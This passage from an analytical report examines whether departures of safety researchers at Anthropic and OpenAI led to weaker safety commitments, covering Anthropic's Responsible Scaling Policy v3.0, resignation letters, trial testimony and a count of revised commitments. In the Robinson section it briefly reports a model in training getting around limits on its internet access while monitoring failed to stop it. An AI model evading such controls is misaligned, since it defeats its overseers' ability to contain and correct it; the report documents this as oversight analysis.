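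These calculations cover one document at one company. Observers also watch OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, and they count closed teams and broken promises as well as policy revisions, so there are many more possible matches across the industry. However, there was no unusual cluster of senior exits just before OpenAI's April 2025 revision. Seven senior people left or changed posts in the preceding year. Random timing would put one or two of those moves in the last 90 days, and there was one, Candela's.

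A fair count would also include strengthened commitments, such as the release pause that Eadicicco reported, which Anthropic announced 83 days after Coxon resigned. If a weakening within 90 days of a departure counts as evidence of erosion, the pause should count as evidence against it.

The calculation counts a junior tester's departure the same as that of the person who wrote the clause that changed. For one person chosen in advance, the chance of leaving in the 15 days before any revision is only 12%, and before version 3.0 it is about 1.5%. A match therefore means more if the person who left had worked on the text, and it could support erosion only if the company was still undecided about the revision when it learned that person was leaving.

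## Anthropic's 2026 policy change: who proposed it and who left

Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic 15 days before version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy took effect, but the timing could be chance. Holden Karnofsky, the employee who led the rewrite, published a long account of how it came about, which is better evidence than the timing. Colleagues and critics then argued with him in public.

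### What version 3.0 removed

The if-then rules in earlier versions used tiers of protection called AI Safety Levels, and Anthropic was supposed to pause if a model was about to need a tier that was not ready. In version 3.0, Anthropic dropped that promise and stopped setting out the higher tiers. It had left those tiers largely undefined, but people generally took them to require security good enough to keep state-backed hackers from stealing a model's weights. Anthropic now includes that kind of protection in its recommendations for the whole industry, but wrote that it "cannot commit to following" them on its own.

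The old promise always had an exception. Under the 2023 text, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version on, it could do so if a rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, pointed out that Anthropic used to start with strict future protections that it could relax if rivals did not match them, whereas it now starts with looser ones that it will tighten if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

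Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations, both involving models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. First, if Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Second, if there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will wait until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. Anthropic itself judges whether either situation has arisen, and admits it will often lack the information to tell.

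Anthropic replaced the pause with two kinds of document. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report, which assesses the overall danger from its public models and from some it uses only internally. It also keeps a Frontier Safety Roadmap of public goals, which it describes as ambitious but achievable, and not as hard commitments. Anthropic kept the protections it already had in place.

GovAI's reviewers, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, disliked the change at first but became more positive after studying it more closely. They had never thought a pause was likely, and they preferred an honest policy to one the company would not follow. They still thought that dropping the promise made Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks.

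### The reasons Anthropic gave

In the policy, Anthropic described its worry about less cautious rivals as a collective action problem. It argued that it would lose its ability to do safety research if it paused alone, but acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

When it announced the change, Anthropic also said its tests had been less decisive than it had hoped. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But those results didn't show that the risk was high either, and a long laboratory trial had left the matter unclear. The company had expected clear results to persuade governments and other developers to act, but the results it got were too ambiguous to do that. It added that American politics had turned against regulation and that a single company might be unable to put the higher protections in place,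 citing the research organisation RAND's view that security against the most capable state hackers is currently unachievable. Anthropic could have defined the higher tiers to be easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat their purpose.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, put more weight on competition. He told *TIME* that stopping training models would not help anyone, and Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* repeated his remark that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Kaplan denied that the change was a U-turn and said that if all of Anthropic's competitors were openly doing the right thing about catastrophic risk, Anthropic would do as well or better.

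### How the rewrite came about

Karnofsky (2026) wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he had been pushing for the change for about a year, had led the work on it and took significant responsibility for it. He also wished it had happened much faster. In 2023 he had worked with METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, to develop the idea of responsible scaling policies. He began advising Anthropic on its policy about a year after the company adopted the first version, and joined full-time in January 2025 with the policy as his main focus. He reported to the Responsible Scaling Officer and could draft changes and argue for them, but could not approve them.

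A second insider's account comes from Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, whose public replies appear in Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Thomas remembered early discussion of something like version 3.0 that staff could read as early as January 2025. Even more of them had been able to see drafts close to the final text for at least three months before he wrote. Together, the two accounts give this sequence:

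| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic adopts the first version |
| About autumn 2024 | Karnofsky starts advising on the policy |
| January 2025 | Karnofsky joins full-time; staff can read early discussion of a new approach |
| February 2025 | Karnofsky starts pushing for what becomes version 3.0 |
| About December 2025, or earlier | Many staff can read drafts close to the final text |
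| 9 February 2026 | Sharma leaves |
| Early 2026, exact date unknown | The board approves the change |
| 24 February 2026 | Version 3.0 takes effect |

Of these events, the board's decision has the least certain date. Mowshowitz could confirm only that it came "very recently". Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, one of the critics, asked when Anthropic had decided that its promises depended on a favourable environment. Thomas replied that there had been no such moment, and described authors' intentions, accumulated practice and drafts that took a long time to finish. The decision, then, took about a year and ended with the board's vote.

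Karnofsky said the main reason for the change was that the old policy was badly designed. He thought public safety targets work when they are hard but achievable. Anthropic had promised to make its models resist attempts to get help with biological and chemical weapons, and he believed the policy had gotten many departments to cooperate, as this required. The policy's higher tiers had no such effect. Leadership thought there was a reasonable chance that models would cross the relevant thresholds within two years, and Karnofsky saw no way to have the required security ready by then without pausing, perhaps for years. Staff could either pursue efforts that were unlikely to succeed or make ordinary improvements and hope the requirement would not apply soon.

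He also thought the promise was distorting Anthropic's judgement of its own models. If the company declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have to stop or slow down, so he felt enormous pressure to conclude that the model had not. He did not think anyone had made an unreasonable call, but he did not want to rely on people continuing to judge reasonably under that pressure.

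### What Sharma said when he left

Sharma joined Anthropic in August 2023 and left on 9 February 2026, the day he shared a long letter to colleagues on X, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Safeguards Lead Sharma Steps Down Over Values and Risk*. He had led the Safeguards Research Team since the company formed it in early 2025. Landymore's *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter* lists Sharma's work there as research on sycophancy (AI models' tendency to flatter users), defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism and one of the first AI safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use).

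In the letter he warned that the world was in peril from interconnected crises, of which AI was only one. He also wrote, in the line most relevant to Anthropic, that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". CNN found only vague references to the company in the letter and no reason for his departure. None of these reports mentions the Responsible Scaling Policy.

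Anthropic told CNN that it was grateful for Sharma's work, and that he had been neither its head of safety nor in charge of its broader safeguards. A company has an interest in making a departure look small, but several headlines did overstate his title. He led a research team. His role matters because the erosion explanation depends on how much influence he had over the policy, and there is no public account of him helping to draft version 3.0 or opposing it.

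His silence about the policy is only modest evidence that he did not leave over it. On 9 February the new text was still unpublished and presumably confidential, so he could hardly have criticised it openly. His sentence about values and actions might have come from someone who had read a draft and disliked it, or from someone who was tired or wanted a different kind of life.

No clearer case has emerged from the public debate over version 3.0. GovAI's review, Mowshowitz's post and the long discussion under Karnofsky's post do not mention anyone who resigned because of the change, although critics would have had good reason to do so. Someone may still have resigned quietly, or after those weeks of debate. Coxon resigned in September, but he had joined after the change, so his resignation is not a clearer case either.

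### Testing the explanations against the dates

Sharma's departure cannot have started the rewrite, because Karnofsky had already been pushing for it for a year and many staff had been reading near-final drafts for weeks or months. At most, Sharma's leaving might have removed an obstacle in the last two weeks before the policy took effect, but nobody has said that he was holding it up.

The content of the change also fits badly with the idea that his exit weakened the policy, because Anthropic gave up the pause and the future security standards but kept its existing protections against biological misuse, the subject he had worked on. It promised to maintain filters at least as robust as its original ones and to extend them to more kinds of misuse if models could help create new weapons.

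It is possible that Sharma left in protest, since the dates gave him time to read a draft, object and leave before the public knew about the change. But the only evidence that he did is one general sentence in his letter, and a protest would explain only his departure, not the rewrite, which had separate origins.

Karnofsky's role is harder to fit into either explanation. His job was to reduce risk from Anthropic's models, so he was safety staff, and he had helped invent this kind of policy. Safety staff also helped write OpenAI's looser framework in 2025, but Karnofsky spent a year arguing for Anthropic's change because he thought it would reduce risk. He did not leave over the change.

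His wife, Daniela Amodei, is Anthropic's president, and a commenter under his post pointed out that he stood to become very rich through his marriage when the company listed on the stock market. This is a fair reason for caution about his motives and judgement, but he had the same family tie in 2023, when he was promoting these policies. He also explained his reasoning in enough detail for outsiders to assess, and GovAI's reviewers, who had no part in the decision, largely accepted it.

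A common cause explains the policy change better than it explains Sharma's departure. Anthropic cited rivals in its policy, and Kaplan cited them too. But competition had been intense throughout Karnofsky's time at the company, and he wrote that his doubts about regulation were not recent, so neither explains the timing of the change. Faster progress in AI explains it better, since Anthropic's leaders had come to think that models might cross the higher thresholds within two years. As that explanation predicts, Anthropic kept the protections it had already built and dropped the ones that would soon have stopped it. But Sharma wrote nothing specific enough to show that the same pressure made him leave.

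### The people who made the promise

Critics of version 3.0 mostly argued about the promise itself. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, said that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Some said the company was ready to pause if it could not protect its models from state-backed hackers. Habryka said he had told them that such protection was unachievable and that Anthropic would change the standard before having to meet it. He said they had mostly dismissed this as ignorance of computer security.

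His main written example is an exchange with Evan Hubinger in 2023. A critic had complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Hubinger replied that the conditions were very clear and that the critic could not have read the policy. After version 3.0, Hubinger said he had been describing the text, not predicting that it would never change. Habryka thought this missed the point, because a company has not committed to pausing if it can rewrite the commitment when the time comes to pause.

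Habryka called Anthropic's old policy obviously unworkable and thought the company was right to abandon it, but he wanted Anthropic to answer for having made the promise. Mowshowitz took a similar view. He credited Anthropic with announcing the change before it had to, but said that people had relied on the old promise and that breaking it would make later cooperation harder. He also noted that Karnofsky, who had advocated the change, was not at the company when it made the commitments.

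That last point suggests a subtler version of the erosion explanation, in which a commitment weakens when responsibility for it passes to someone who never made it. This can happen even if nobody resigns in protest and the number of safety staff stays the same. Someone who has told friends and recruits that the company will pause has a reputation to protect and may feel personally bound, while a successor who never told anyone that is freer to judge the commitment by its results.

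In a comment on Karnofsky's post, aysja wrote that people had expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards over time, but not to abandon the rule that danger would trigger a pause, and that some had made career decisions based on it. Karnofsky replied, "You're welcome to this view, but it isn't mine." He said other large projects of his had changed almost beyond recognition, and he had expected the same of a completely new kind of policy. He accepted that there was probably some truth in the claims about broken promises, but said he had seen few specifics about who had promised what to whom. He could not recall coming across such promises himself, though he had been at Anthropic for only about a year.

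The critics have the stronger case about the promises. Habryka described specific conversations. Even he thought Karnofsky had been consistent, which suggests that other employees had given the stronger assurances. Thomas, who supported the new policy, agreed that he and others had presented the old one as more ironclad than it was, and called this poor judgement. He also accepted that it had played some role in recruiting people who cared about safety. Karnofsky wrote that Anthropic was responsible for giving the impression of a binding promise.

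But this version of the erosion explanation also implies that the people who made the promise would have kept it, and the evidence for that is weak. Hubinger, who was still at Anthropic, said that the old approach had depended on governments turning such policies into law, that this was now extremely unlikely, and that people should expect less from it. Sam Bowman, another Anthropic researcher, said the company had misjudged how favourable politics would be by 2026. Thomas felt something like grief for the spirit of the first version, but thought the new one was better. Employees have reasons to support their company in public, though Thomas also openly criticised it. At least some of the people who had defended the promise seem to have changed their minds without leaving.

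The new policy might still have taken a different form if someone else had held Karnofsky's job. Karnofsky considered having Anthropic publish the reports and goals while keeping the commitment to pause, but he thought staff could not work towards two incompatible sets of goals. He also considered waiting until Anthropic needed the exception in the old policy and then using it openly, but he expected that this would alarm nobody and would teach other companies that they could drop such promises when they became inconvenient. Someone who had personally vouched for the commitment to pause might have weighed these options differently. Karnofsky evidently still had to persuade people, since he described the revision as a long and effortful process.

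The critics also doubted that a looser policy was the right response to the pressure Karnofsky had described. aysja argued that if the prospect of a pause tempted Anthropic to understate risks, that was a reason to trust its self-regulation less, yet the company had responded by weakening its commitments. Karnofsky answered that he meant the ordinary psychological pressure people feel against admitting bad news, not orders from executives, and that flexible rules were not necessarily more reckless than strict ones. Mowshowitz promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at a real sacrifice. The release pause in November is a partial test, because it limited who could use the new models but did not stop their development.

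### The insider rule of May 2025

Anthropic's smaller revision of 14 May 2025, version 2.2, is a useful comparison because it also weakened a specific protection on a known date. Until then, the security standard for the third safety level had covered all insiders except highly sophisticated ones under the influence of a foreign state. Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders, so the standard no longer required Anthropic to stop a skilled employee from stealing a model's weights.

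Anthropic said the main danger at this level came from many people using a model without safeguards, and that they were more likely to get one by defeating the safeguards than by stealing the model. It also said few employees were capable of such a theft. Karnofsky later said the old wording had confused people inside the company. Some colleagues thought they had to stop even sophisticated technical staff with authorised access from stealing the model, which he considered unrealistic in the time available, while others had always assumed a lower standard.

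About a week after the revision, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model for which it activated the third level of protection. The company had loosened the rule just before it had to apply it, as it did on a larger scale nine months later. Public accounts do not link any resignation to the revision. Karnofsky, who later led the 2026 rewrite, had by then been working on the policy full-time for four months.

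## What departing researchers' accounts can and cannot show

A researcher who leaves an AI company can describe what happened there before they left, but usually not the effects of their departure. Jan Leike knew firsthand whether his team was short of computing power in early 2024. If OpenAI later dropped a test because nobody like him was left to insist on it, only people still at the company could know that.

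Departing researchers' accounts can directly support the protest explanation, in which staff leave because commitments have weakened. They can hardly support the erosion explanation, in which the departures themselves weaken commitments. This doesn't count against erosion, because the people who could confirm it are those who stayed, and they speak publicly much less often.

A partial exception is that departing researchers can describe the effects of earlier departures, because they were still on staff at the time. The parts of their accounts that best show whether departures weaken safety commitments are therefore usually about someone else's exit.

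### Eight accounts compared

A departure would be a clear case of protest if the person names a specific commitment, the company had weakened it before they left, and they had objected without success. The table applies these three tests to eight people who publicly explained why they left, and lists the cause each of them gave.

| Person and date of leaving | Named a specific commitment? | Weakened before the exit? | Objected and failed? | Cause given |
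|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo, April 2024 | No | Unclear | Not stated | Shift towards products, with safety staff losing influence |
| Jan Leike, May 2024 | Partly (computing power for his team) | Yes | Yes | Products put ahead of safety |
| Miles Brundage, October 2024 | No | Not claimed | Raised concerns, result not stated | Limits on publishing and a wish for independence |
| Steven Adler, November 2024 | Only later (tests on fine-tuned models) | No, five months afterwards | Not stated | Race between developers |
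| Mrinank Sharma, February 2026 | No | Unclear | Not stated | Pressure to set values aside, and wider crises |
| Zoë Hitzig, February 2026 | Yes (limits on advertising) | No, but she expected it | Not stated | Decision to introduce advertising |
| Jacob Coxon, September 2026 | No | Not claimed | Not stated | Race between developers |
| David Robinson, October 2026 | No | Not claimed | Seldom had the chance | Culture of trial and error |

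Some of these entries are judgement calls. For example, if a board with safety-minded directors counts as a commitment, then Kokotajlo named a commitment that OpenAI had lost before he left. Sharma's letter is the hardest to classify. He wrote of constant "pressures to set aside what matters most", according to Tech Brew (2026), and planned to study poetry, but he did not say what he had felt pressure to do.

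Only Leike's account comes close to having all three features. Most of the other researchers objected to their company's direction or to the whole industry's, which suggests that weakening a single clause of a safety commitment seldom makes someone leave.

However, the accounts may be vaguer than the real reasons, because leavers usually still owe their old employer confidentiality, as Sharma presumably did.

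### Brundage's wish for independence

Miles Brundage gave one of the longest explanations for leaving, and most of it concerned his own work. He told colleagues that he expected to have more impact in the non-profit sector, where he would have more independence and could publish freely. He had helped write several versions of OpenAI's publication rules and accepted that an AI company needs some limits on publishing, but he wrote that "for me the constraints have become too much". He also felt he had already told executives and the board much of what he thought OpenAI needed to do.

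He did not accuse OpenAI of breaking a promise. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading developer was ready for AGI, and that the world wasn't ready either. He doubted that OpenAI's leaders would dispute this. He was pleased that the company was investing more in its safety culture, and it offered to support his independent research.

Journalists gave more negative accounts of Brundage's departure. *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024) reported it alongside a former researcher's claim that OpenAI had broken copyright law, and said both cases raised serious questions about the company's culture and direction. The Obsolete Newsletter suspected that the timing had something to do with OpenAI's plan to restructure as a for-profit company. It quoted an observer who inferred that if Brundage had finished giving advice, executives must not have been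 listening. It also suggested that Brundage might have kept his criticism mild so that other safety-minded people would still join OpenAI.

This may be right, but the same reasoning could be used to read any polite farewell as a concealed complaint. A statement Brundage made in 2019 is better evidence because it predates these events. He said he was worried at first when OpenAI created its for-profit arm that year, since its non-profit status had helped attract him. He came round because OpenAI had taken steps to protect its mission and because so many colleagues had raised the same concern, which he found reassuring.

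By October 2024 many of those colleagues had gone. The newsletter's author checked four papers Brundage co-wrote in 2019 and 2020 and found that only five of their 29 OpenAI authors still worked at the company. At the departure rate that SignalFire's figures imply for OpenAI, about 11 would have remained. One of Brundage's two reasons for trusting the company had become much weaker. He did not say he left because of this, but it is the closest his account comes to supporting erosion.

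His complaint about publishing also matches the chilling effect Kokotajlo had described. The two men left six months apart and differed in how harshly they judged the company, so their agreement on this point is some evidence for it.

### Adler's criticism after he left

Steven Adler left OpenAI in mid-November 2024 after four years working on safety. When he announced his departure in late January 2025, he called the race to build AGI a "very risky gamble", Fortune reported. He argued that even a developer that wanted to act responsibly would feel pressure to speed up if its rivals cut corners. His argument supports the common-cause explanation and was not a complaint about any particular promise.

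Adler gave specifics only when OpenAI had published something he could criticise. He first did so in April 2025, when he objected to the removal of tests on fine-tuned models. He called the change quiet because OpenAI had left it out of its own list of changes. He had little more evidence of how the company had reached that decision than any other careful reader did.

Adler raised a second case in an October 2025 essay for *The New York Times*. In 2021, when he led product safety, OpenAI discovered that a customer's text-adventure game was producing a great deal of sexual material, some of it involving children. After months of debate, the company banned erotic uses of its models. In October 2025, Sam Altman announced that OpenAI planned to allow erotica for verified adults, and said the company had mitigated serious mental health problems among users. Adler replied that the public deserved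 proof. OpenAI had just published figures on how many users showed signs of conditions such as psychosis, but he pointed out that it gave no earlier figures for comparison.

Adler helped set a limit, and within a year of his departure the company planned to relax it. The timing looks like erosion, but Adler could not know whether his absence made any difference, and Altman's stated reason had nothing to do with staffing. Only someone who attended the 2025 meetings could say whether anybody there argued as Adler would have.

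### Robinson on trial and error

David Robinson, who had worked at OpenAI for three and a half years and overseen the safety reports for 12 model launches, published his reasons for leaving in *The Atlantic* on 3 October 2026. The news site Bot Mutiny relays long passages from his account in *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026).

He mainly criticized what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, which means releasing a system, looking for problems and then improving the safeguards. He argued that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable. One of his examples was the attack on Hugging Face. In another, which 程 describes, a model in training got around the limits on its internet access after OpenAI had tightened security. The monitoring system alerted staff but failed to shut the model down.

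Robinson also quoted Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had joined OpenAI's board a few weeks earlier and had warned of a real risk that people could soon lose control of AI irreversibly. Robinson argued that if Christiano was right, the time for trial and error was over, because there might be no chance to correct a mistake.

He held up nuclear plants as a model and wrote that he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of keeping aeroplanes, reactors or the financial system safe. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), he thought new rules and laws would not be enough without a change of culture. His opinion is notable because he had spent years writing down what OpenAI would do about severe risks, and reportedly led the drafting of its Preparedness Framework.

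Robinson's account does not fit the protest explanation well, because OpenAI had practised iterative deployment openly for years and had not promised to stop. He thought the same practice had become more dangerous as the models improved. His account is closer to the version of the common-cause explanation in which faster AI progress puts pressure on everyone, although he did not connect that pressure to a weakened commitment.

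Robinson also considered whether he should have stayed to fight for larger changes, but he wrote that he and his colleagues were so busy "sprinting" that they "seldom had the chance to consider big changes". He concluded that much of the incentive for safety had to come from outside the company. His account is a problem for the erosion explanation, which assumes that safety staff can defend commitments while they remain. If his experience was typical, keeping safety staff does little good unless managers also give them time to argue.

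OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. He also cited work on better monitoring and closer cooperation with outside evaluators. According to Constantin, OpenAI shelved the launch of a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, that same week after it failed the company's own safety tests. That is evidence for part of Pusateri's reply, but Robinson's criticism was that the company relied too much on finding problems late, not that it ignored them once it found them.

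### Testimony in Musk v. OpenAI

Some former staff have spoken under oath. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, sued the company, Altman, Greg Brockman and Microsoft in 2024, accusing them of betraying OpenAI's non-profit mission. The trial began in April 2026 in a federal court in Oakland, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026).

Rosie Campbell, Brundage's former colleague on the AGI Readiness team, gave the testimony that bears most on timing. According to NeuronFeed, she said that OpenAI was "very research-focused" when she joined in 2021 and people often talked about AGI and safety, but that it gradually became more like a product company. She left in 2024 after OpenAI disbanded her team. A news report carried by Sarkari Forms summarised her testimony as describing a slow erosion of the company's safety teams, which prompted her to leave.

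Despite the word "erosion", that sequence is closer to protest, because the company cut back its safety teams first and Campbell left as a result. It remains unclear whether Brundage's departure helped end the team. If it did, and the team's end then drove Campbell out, the departures and the cuts formed a short feedback loop. Sworn testimony supports the last step, that Campbell left because the team ended.

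Campbell also described how Microsoft made GPT-4 available in India through its Bing search engine in 2022, before OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board, which was meant to review such releases, had evaluated the model. She left about two years later. OpenAI therefore had safety staff when this safeguard failed, and the failure alone did not make her resign.

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, said in recorded testimony that Altman would tell one person one thing and another person "completely the opposite", and that he was at times deceptive with her, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). If her account is accurate, it is harder to date when a commitment weakened. Two honest people could disagree about when a promise lapsed because one had heard it was firm and the other had heard it was not. Something like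 this may have happened with the Superalignment team, which took the compute pledge seriously while Murati reportedly thought it had never been realistic.

Witnesses under oath have a stronger reason to be accurate than people posting on social media. But they answer the questions lawyers choose to ask. Musk's lawyers called Campbell, and Musk owns a competing AI company. Altman testified that Musk had wanted to control OpenAI and profit from it. The trial was about whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission, so the lawyers had little reason to establish whether a particular resignation came before or after a particular policy draft.

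### Money, hindsight and silence

From 2019 at the latest, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign lifelong agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused stood to lose equity they had already earned. According to The Obsolete Newsletter, this equity often made up most of their pay. Kokotajlo refused to sign and gave the details to the news site Vox, which published them the day after Leike's last day at OpenAI.

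OpenAI reversed the policy within a week. It removed the clause from its exit papers, told former employees it would not cancel their vested equity, and released most of them from the agreements. Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to people's equity, but Vox then published company documents he had signed that contained similar terms.

Silence or a friendly farewell from someone who left before late May 2024 is therefore weak evidence that they were content. Ilya Sutskever posted an optimistic farewell days before the reversal, and it included none of the complaints about Altman that he later made at the trial. No public evidence shows that the agreement shaped what he wrote.

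Brundage, Adler and Robinson all left after the reversal, so the old agreements cannot explain what they chose not to say.

Money can also make people's motives for speaking look suspect. 程 reports that Robinson's essay drew many comments noting that safety staff seem to raise moral objections once their shares have vested. Some commenters wanted every public resignation letter to disclose how much stock the writer held. Others answered that people without savings cannot afford to speak, and that being able to afford it does not make someone wrong. The second group has the better argument about whether a claim is true. But if only wealthy people can speak, the public record will contain few accounts from junior staff, who may have run the tests that a company later dropped.

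Robinson had also hired a public relations firm, though he wrote that the decision to speak was his alone. There is less reason to suspect Coxon's motives, because he gave up Anthropic equity by leaving when he did and said he was quitting the industry. Leike joined a rival within weeks, which gained if people thought OpenAI careless, so it matters that other people confirmed his complaint about computing power.

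Hindsight is harder to correct for. In August 2024, Kokotajlo called November 2023 the point of no return for OpenAI, but few people there seem to have seen it that way at the time. Most of the staff signed the letter that helped bring Altman back, and Brundage was among the first. At least one signatory who spoke to the newsletter's writer later changed their mind after learning more. People who left months afterwards may remember having doubts in November that they formed only in the spring.

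A statement made in the week someone leaves, such as Leike's thread, is probably a better guide to their motives than one made years later, such as Sutskever's testimony. But the later statement may be better informed about what executives were doing.

Only a few of the safety staff in Kokotajlo's count of departures have explained in any detail why they left. People with a grievance are more likely to write a public letter, so the published accounts probably make leaving in protest look more common than it is. But people with the most specific grievances may also know the most confidential information and therefore say the least, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

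### Three researchers OpenAI dismissed

The protest explanation does not apply to dismissals, because the company chooses them. As with Mądry's reassignment, the same priorities could cause both the removal and any later weakening of safety commitments.

On 1 October 2026 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, who had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI said it dismissed them for breaking its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026). The *Journal* later named them as Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

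A week later, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published an open letter to OpenAI's safety committees, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They wrote that they had worked within the company's norms as they then stood. Korbak had been the technical contact for the outside evaluator METR in the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. The letter describes the investigation as unprecedented, with internal policies still taking shape at the time. Balesni had been seeking agreement between companies to keep models "monitorable", meaning that people can follow what a model is doing by reading the reasoning it writes out. He said he had discussed this with board members and senior executives, and had removed sensitive details before sharing anything.

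Wang's case was different. According to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026), she wrote on X that OpenAI told her it had fired her for opening an executive's email. She said the company had given her access to the inbox for recruiting and had failed to remove it when she asked. She also said she had opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes. All three denied being the source of a leak to *The Information* about new model designs that would be harder to monitor.

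OpenAI said an investigation had found a "pattern of misconduct" that went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluator. A research leader praised the three researchers' work in an internal memo but insisted that the decision had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. The company did not say which policies they had broken. According to 程, Joshua Achiam, who had left OpenAI in July, argued that the kind of information mattered a great deal in judging whether such a severe step was justified. Outsiders do not know what the information was, so they have no good way to choose between the two accounts.

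One fact in the researchers' own letter supports OpenAI's denial of retaliation. They wrote that 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition in favour of "pacing", a term Wang had coined for slowing AI development. OpenAI evidently did not dismiss hundreds of people, so calling for a slowdown was not enough to get someone fired. But the three had also worked unusually closely with outside researchers, and they allege that OpenAI punished them for that or for being outspoken, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). The petition does not show whether OpenAI would have been more lenient about the same breach by someone whose work it found less awkward.

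They also warned that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They may have heard this from friends still at the company, but by then they could not observe it themselves.

The part of the letter most useful for the question of cause concerns a promise that OpenAI had not yet weakened. On 12 September, Altman had committed the company to giving independent evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. The three feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a pretext to back out of this promise or to end its work with METR. OpenAI told NPR that it had not abandoned the commitment.

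Most of the evidence about erosion comes from people who looked back after a commitment had weakened and asked which staff had left. In this case, three advocates of outside scrutiny left on a known date and predicted which commitment was at risk before its text had changed. If OpenAI keeps its promise to evaluators, that will be evidence against the idea that such commitments depend on particular advocates. If it retreats, that will support the idea somewhat, although the executives who dismissed the researchers might have retreated anyway.

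### Colleagues who stayed

Evan Hubinger's reply to Coxon is the best-known public statement by someone who stayed. Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, estimated a more than 10% chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", as Stanciuc reported.

This is stronger evidence about the state of safety work than Coxon's thread, because Hubinger was responsible for some of that work, while Coxon had spent four months at Anthropic in a different part of the company. Hubinger was also admitting something unflattering about his own field and employer. He probably took only a modest risk in doing so, since Dario Amodei said within days that he largely agreed with Coxon.

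Hubinger's reply is less useful for deciding between the explanations, because he mentioned no weakened commitment and no colleague whose absence had mattered. It does show that alarm doesn't determine who leaves, since he and Coxon held similar views about the danger but drew opposite conclusions about where to work.

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who spent two years at OpenAI on leave from his university, was on the Superalignment team when the team's leaders resigned. He wrote in *Openness on OpenAI* that Leike's resignation had shocked him and others. Leike had been in dispute with OpenAI's leaders for some time, so evidently even a colleague on his own team could miss how serious the dispute had become. Aaronson decided to spend his remaining months at OpenAI doing what he could for safety, including working towards the release of a watermark, a hidden signal that identifies text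 as AI-generated.

His surprise is a reason for caution about testimony from people who stay. They can report that a test stopped or a request failed, but they may not know who had defended it in meetings they did not attend. They also have jobs and shares to protect, and colleagues who found the company's choices intolerable have usually left.

The most direct testimony for erosion still comes from the five anonymous sources who told Kahn that the Superalignment team's access to computing power got worse once Sutskever was absent. They described how the team's requests fared before and after it lost an advocate, which departing researchers can rarely do for their own exits.

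## Whether commitments also weakened where safety staff stayed

If commitments weaken only because the people who defended them have left, companies that kept their safety staff should have kept their commitments too. One company that lost no important safety staff and weakened its commitments anyway would show that departures are not necessary for commitments to weaken. Outsiders can check fairly well whether a company's commitments weakened, because companies publish their frameworks, but they can rarely check whether safety staff left in the same period.

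### How Zhu traced 710 commitments

Zhu's *Silent Revision*, published in September 2026, provides the most systematic evidence on the commitments. Zhu collected every public version of twelve developers' safety frameworks that could still be found. Only seven developers had published more than one version, and Zhu compared twelve pairs of successive versions from those seven.

Zhu looked for each commitment from an older version in the newer one and recorded whether the company had kept, strengthened, weakened or removed it, or moved it to a less binding place. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered what the commitment covered, what triggered it, who was involved, how firmly it bound the company, how much the company would disclose, or what a bad result would lead to.

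The older versions contained about 540 commitments. Companies weakened, removed or moved 230 of them, strengthened about 76, and left the rest materially unchanged. So 75% of the material changes to existing commitments made them weaker. The total of 710 also includes 173 commitments that companies added. If these count as strengthenings, the share of weakening changes falls to 48%. The 75% figure covers only existing commitments, so it doesn't show whether the frameworks as a whole became less demanding.

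Zhu's counts for the five developers with the most relevant records are below. They exclude one trivial revision by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

| Revision | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | 47 | 10 | 22 |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | 56 | 4 | 26 |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | 30 | 2 | 10 |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | 17 | 7 | 8 |
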